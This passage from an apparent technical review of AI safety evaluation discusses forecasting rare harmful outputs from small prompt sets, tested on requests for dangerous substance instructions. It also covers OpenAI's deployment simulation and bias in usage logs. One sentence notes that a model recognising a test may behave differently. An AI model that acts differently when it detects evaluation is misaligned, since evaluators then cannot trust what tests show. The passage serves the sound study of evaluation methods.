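In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with every tenfold increase in n. The worst prompt's predicted elicitation probability is then about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million.

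A behaviour can become likely overall even if no single prompt often causes it. The probability that at least one of n answers shows it is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n)

With a million prompts, each with an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, this is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the results for larger sets, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. The table shows their average errors, converted from a logarithmic scale into factors. The alternative method fits a bell curve to all the test results, while the method being tested uses only the ten highest.

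| Forecast | Typical error, ten highest | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen elicitation probability | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 prompts) | factor of 20 | factor of 320 |

The forecasts were better with larger test sets. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, the method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time. A developer could use the method to find out that a test set is too small, but a factor of ten is a large error for an assessor who has to check a limit on θ.

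Most of these forecasts concern the probability that a model will produce one specific harmful sentence. A smaller test counted any answer containing a key term, such as the name of an ingredient. In that test, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would have more than a 50% chance of producing such an answer.

The method still needs test prompts that resemble those the model receives in use. Jones and colleagues assumed that both come from the same distribution and did not test what happens when the prompts in use change, for instance because attackers adapt. Their prompts came from a model instructed to seek dangerous information, so the results do not give failure rates for ordinary users. They also checked forecasts only for sets at most 1,000 times as large as the test set, and a large service receives far more prompts than that.

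They compare their approach with searches that optimise a prompt until the model misbehaves. Such a search can find behaviours too rare to occur in use, and it can miss others by changing the wrong part of the input. PGD has the same weaknesses when testers use it to judge reliability.

### Evaluations built from recorded use

Developers of widely used models can draw test prompts from their own records. OpenAI does this with a method it calls deployment simulation. It takes recent conversations between users and an older model, chosen to be representative of recent use, removes one of the older model's replies and everything after it, and has a new model write a replacement. An automated check then looks for unwanted behaviour.

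For GPT-5.4, this method predicted whether each kind of unwanted behaviour would become more or less common after release. Among behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. A test with deliberately difficult prompts was correct 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. This is direct evidence that representative prompts can predict behaviour in use better than difficult ones, although predicting the direction of a change is easier than estimating a failure rate.

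OpenAI adds that models do not seem able to distinguish the simulated conversations from real ones. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. The company can also find rarer behaviours by simulating more conversations, without people writing more tests. A 95% chance of finding a behaviour that occurs in one reply in 100,000 would still require about 300,000 simulated replies.

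Outside researchers usually cannot see users' private conversations with a company's chatbot, so OpenAI tested whether they could instead use WildChat, a public collection of such conversations. The company reports that simulations based on WildChat predicted real failure rates surprisingly accurately, even though the conversations were two to three years older than the use they were meant to represent. The predictions were worst where use had changed most, especially for technical work and for agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Only someone with access to private data could measure these errors, so outside researchers would not know when an old public collection had become misleading.

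Usage logs also have selection problems. They contain no conversations from people who gave up on the service, and they may leave out customers who object to the use of their data. Zhao notes that important groups of users may appear rarely in the logs, and that privacy rules limit how closely an assessor can study any one group. For a small group, he considers it better to report a cautious bound, or to say that the evidence does not support the claim, than to force an estimate.

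User ratings are even less representative. Suppose a service fails in 2% of conversations, and 10% of users leave a rating after a failure but only 1% after a success. About 17% of the ratings would come from failed conversations, more than eight times the true failure rate. A random sample of conversations avoids this bias.

A log also records how people used the old model. If a new model can do more, people may give it tasks that the log does not contain. The earlier replies in each recorded conversation also come from the old model, so replacing a single reply cannot show how the new model's own mistakes would affect the rest of the conversation. The problem is worse for agents because each action can change the files or websites the agent sees next.

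Choosing which recorded answers to check is also harder when the output is free text. Asgari and colleagues limited their comparison of sampling methods to classification because scores such as confidence have no direct equivalent for a long generated answer.
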